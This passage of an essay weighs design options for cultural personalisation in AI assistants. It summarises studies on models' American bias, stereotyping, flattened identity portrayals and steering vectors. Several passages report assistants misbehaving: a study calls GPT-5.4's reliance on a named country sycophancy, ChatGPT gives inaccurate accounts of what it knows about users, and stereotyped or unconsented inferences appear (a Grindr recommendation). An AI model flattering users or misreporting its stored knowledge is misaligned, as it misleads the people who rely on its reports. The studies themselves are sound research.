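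Willingness to use personalization also fell sharply with experience. About 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would use its memory in future, but only 26% chose to keep personalization on at the end of the study. Privacy, their most common worry, is less of an objection to a cultural frame because the user decides what to put in it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users in two countries, about 17% had to set a frame before the result matched that of a country-based default. The rates for choosing a model are well below 17%, and the rate for supplying a name is well above it. So people would probably set a frame too rarely if they had to find it in a menu, but might set one often enough if the assistant asked everyone a simple question.

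### Asking at the start, guessing, or asking when it matters

An assistant could ask about culture when a person first opens it. Like a choice screen, this would reach people who never look at their settings. But a new user who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to think carefully about how she would want questions about weddings answered. She may just pick her nationality. The developer would then have a label she chose, but little more information than her location already gave.

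Another design has the model infer the frame, usually from the user's language. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. The researchers wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the legal drinking age is or when the tax year ends. They asked 32 models these questions in 12 languages without naming a country, and compared the replies with the correct answers for 49 places.

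In the other 11 languages, the models gave the American answer 50% of the time. A model with no bias would have given it about 26% of the time, because some countries share an answer with the United States. In 17.5% of responses, the models added the American answer to a correct local one, and in 6.5% they gave the American answer instead of the local one. Models were more biased after developers trained them to follow instructions.

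Even a model without American bias can't identify a user's country from their language. French is an official language in 29 countries, and the models favoured France over Haiti and Mali. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia. A Honduran who writes in Spanish is therefore likely to get an answer suited to another Spanish-speaking country.

The user's location would fix many of these mistakes, and assistants often have it. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people ask assistants for restaurants, 59% of ChatGPT's answers and 81% of Gemini's were local, not counting answers that listed only chains. But location helps with facts about a place more than with a person's values. An assistant can use the Tamil doctor's location in Toronto to give the Canadian emergency number, but it can't assume from that location that the doctor wants a Canadian wedding.

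The remaining design is for the model to ask about the user's culture only when the answer depends on it. GPT-4o came close to doing this by accident in one experiment. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the likelier of two names or cities "here" without saying where "here" was. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. The researchers counted these refusals as failures, but "Which country are you in?" would be a good reply in a conversation.

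Few questions need a cultural frame, so a model that asks users to set one may often interrupt them unnecessarily. Suppose that 50 of a person's 1,000 questions depend on her culture. A model that recognizes 90% of those, and wrongly asks about 5% of the others, will interrupt her 45 times when it needs to and about 48 times when it doesn't. It could interrupt her less by remembering her answers, but then it would have to judge whether what she said about her wedding also applies to her father's funeral.

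The best combination is probably to use location for facts such as emergency numbers, and to ask people about their values when a question first depends on them. People would then describe what they want while facing a real decision. This judgment is based on each design's weaknesses, since nobody has published a comparison of the three designs with real users.

### What happens when a user names a country

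Models often have local knowledge but don't use it until someone names the place. Veselovsky and colleagues give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but it answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. Across seven models and four languages, models usually scored at least 10 percentage points higher when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in the local language and didn't.

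Advice is harder to test because it has no correct answer. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a career abroad that would mean leaving ageing parents, and a manager's bad decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered them for users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

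Jeripity Venkata used four conditions to separate the effect of language from the effect of naming a country. In two of them, the user adds a sentence such as "I am from India."

| Language of the question | Does the user name a country? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| The country's main language | No | 3.94 |
| The country's main language | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

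Naming the country had the largest effect in all three models. It shifted Gemini's answers by 1.21 standard deviations, GPT-5.4's by 0.61 and Claude's by 0.55. Changing only the language shifted them by 0.75, 0.32 and 0.39, respectively. These figures are rough because the first row of the table is based on only ten answers from each model.

Nigeria provides a cleaner comparison because its questions were in English throughout. Adding "I am from Nigeria" noticeably lowered the average score, from 4.17 to 3.77, but the advice stayed well on the individualist side. Naming the country made the advice in the local language more collectivist in seven of the nine countries outside the United States, and slightly more individualist in the other two, Brazil and Germany.

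Once the user had named a country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. Both effects are small, and Gemini's wouldn't pass the usual correction for testing three models at once. Still, they give developers a reason to be cautious about treating language as a cultural setting, because switching to Hindi may affect two assistants differently.

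Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's reliance on the named country as a kind of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A supporter of individual choice would disagree, arguing that if a woman says where she is from because she wants the model to take it into account, the model should do so, whatever language she types in.

The study also compares the advice with the World Values Survey, a set of national opinion surveys, and finds the advice too individualist everywhere except Japan. The size of these gaps is doubtful. The benchmark puts several countries' averages at the end of the scale, which would be possible only if every respondent had given the same extreme answer. It also uses attitudes to divorce to judge advice about an arranged marriage. The comparison of the four conditions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the survey, but both comparisons rely on machine-translated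 questions and AI judges.

Naming a country can make a model's advice fit its users less well, if the benchmark is even roughly right about Japan. The survey scores Japanese people as more individualist than the advice models give them. Saying "I am from Japan" lowered the advice's individualism score further, from 3.90 to 3.63 when the question was in Japanese. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models learned an old picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

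### Closer to India, further from France

A questionnaire study found a similar split between countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models 24 questions from a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models answered once with no country named and once for each of six countries. The researchers then measured the distance between a model and a country as

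D = |m₁ − s₁| + |m₂ − s₂| + … + |m₆ − s₆|

where m is the model's score on a dimension and s is the country's score in the human survey. A distance of 60 means that the model is off by 10 points per dimension on average.

When no country was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, including GPT-5 (87) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 (52). Naming the country moved the models closer to India by 22% in total, to Japan by 19%, to China by 17% and to the United States by 13%, but moved them about 4% further from Iran and 14% further from France.

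Seven of the eight models improved in total across the six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, and Luther and Brown report a 16.7% improvement for GPT-5. Meta's Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases.

The French result is the strangest. Every model ended up closer to the United States than to France when the researchers asked for French answers:

| Model, answering for France | Distance from France | Distance from the United States |
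|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 129 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 159 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 209 | 60 |
| Mistral Large | 212 | 132 |

GPT-5's answers for France were slightly closer to the United States (75) than its answers for the United States were (83). Mistral Large, a French model, was further from France than every other model except GPT-4.1. The models may have treated "French" as "Western" and given the Western answers they had learned best, which are American. A French user who set a national frame would see the answers change and might reasonably assume that they had become more French.

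Like other questionnaire results, these distances can shift when researchers change the format, and most of the variation on each dimension came from one or two questions. The broad pattern is more believable than any single distance. Naming a country usually changes a model's answers, but not always in the right direction, which fits the audit of personal advice.

### The same frame in a different task

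People who set a cultural frame will use it for more than advice. They may ask for a school essay or a video script, and the type of task can also change the values in the text.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured this with more than 1.2 million choices by five models. In one experiment, a model had to choose which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or a more interesting culture. It chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The researchers compared the choices for each pair of settings.

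The choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, when chance would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60. Rewording the question, which was tested on one of the Llama models, made a significant difference in only 10% of tests. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries in the video script and more towards rich ones when they had no task. So answers given without a task aren't a neutral baseline, although most tests of cultural prompting use them.

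In another experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money and preventing a war. Their overall ranking of the outcomes hardly changed from task to task, but how much one outcome was worth in terms of another changed a lot. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

Trhlik and colleagues didn't test cultural frames, so nobody knows whether a model given one would express the same values across tasks. A developer who offers frames should test this, because a user who checks her frame by asking for advice would have no reason to expect different values when the model writes an essay.

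*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared answers from 800 people's own accounts with answers from the same models without an account. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers without an account but in 35% of those from real accounts. Years of saved conversations could strengthen a cultural frame or weaken it, and a test without an account would miss either effect.

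### How a named group becomes a stereotype

A model can give a cultural frame too much weight. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for users who said they were White. In real accounts, half of which belonged to Black people, ChatGPT recommended the film to one person out of 400.

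On real accounts, ChatGPT's food suggestions were generic rather than stereotyped. Asked for five cuisines, it suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 people and Ethiopian to four. Black participants worried more than White participants, and women more than men, about both generic and stereotyped answers. A cultural label may replace generic answers with stereotyped ones.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) looked at why this happens. They asked four models from 2023 to speak as members of 16 American groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and compared the results with what 3,200 people wrote. Some of these people described their own group, and others imitated someone else's.

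For several groups, the models sounded more like people imitating the group than like its members. GPT-4, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers' explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so the phrase "a blind person" often appears in text by sighted people, and a model told to speak as "a blind person" draws on that text. Using a name common among Black Americans instead of "Black man" or "Black woman" made the models sound more like actual members, though not fully.

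The models' answers were also less varied than people's. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three. Non-binary participants disagreed about pronouns, for example, while the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

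Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame this flattening on training that rewards the likeliest text, and conclude that newer models won't easily escape it. That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose 60% of a group would answer A and 40% would answer B, and a model gives A with probability q. The usual training penalty is

−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q))

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the true share. So learning to predict text should preserve a minority view, at least in theory. Preference training is a likelier cause, since it can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly all of a model's answers. If so, developers could reduce the problem by training on more varied answers.

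A later test suggests that flattening may be weaker in better models. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and measured how similar the versions were. Naming the country in the prompt raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for a small Google model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, an increase that could be due to chance. But an AI judge rated the stories as more stereotyped when the prompt named a country.

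They also tried a method that doesn't put the country into the prompt. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these for questions with a cultural context and for questions without one, and took the difference, v. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of v to its internal state h:

new h = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The resulting stories were local but as varied as before, and less stereotyped than those from a named country. Users can't do this in an ordinary chatbot, so a developer would have to build it into the setting.

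Not all of these experiments test what people would use a cultural frame for. A model could be bad at speaking as a Tamil woman but good at advising one. The risk is greatest when the model is given only a cultural label.

### A frame the user describes and one the system guesses

A user can give much more than a label. The bride might write, "My family is Tamil but not religious. My parents are paying, and we will choose the date ourselves," which rules out several stereotypes. There is some indirect evidence that such detail helps. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson gave models personal descriptions of at least five sentences, covering things like pets and favourite meals, the answers were usually more varied than when they gave them a race, gender or age. They didn't check whether the answers suited anyone in particular, so the added variety may not mean greater accuracy.

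When a model guesses the user's cultural frame, the user doesn't have to set one but may not notice if the guess is wrong. In the study of real accounts, ChatGPT was asked for dating apps and recommended Grindr, which mainly serves queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom said they were queer men. Even a correct guess may be unwelcome on a subject like sexuality, because the person never agreed to share that information.

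Users can't reliably find out what an assistant has assumed by asking it. Among people who had put their name in the settings, ChatGPT told 39% that it didn't know their name. Among those who hadn't, it gave a name for 24% (36 people), and 15 of those names were wrong. If an assistant uses a cultural frame, the app should display the stored text so that users don't have to rely on the model's account of it.

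The earlier compromise, a guess that the user can see and change, could be a short draft. The assistant would write it after a few conversations about the wedding and use it only if the bride approves. Correcting a draft is easier than filling an empty box, so this would help people who can't say in advance what they want personalized. But many would presumably approve whatever the assistant wrote, just as many people never change a default, so the draft should include only what the bride has said herself.
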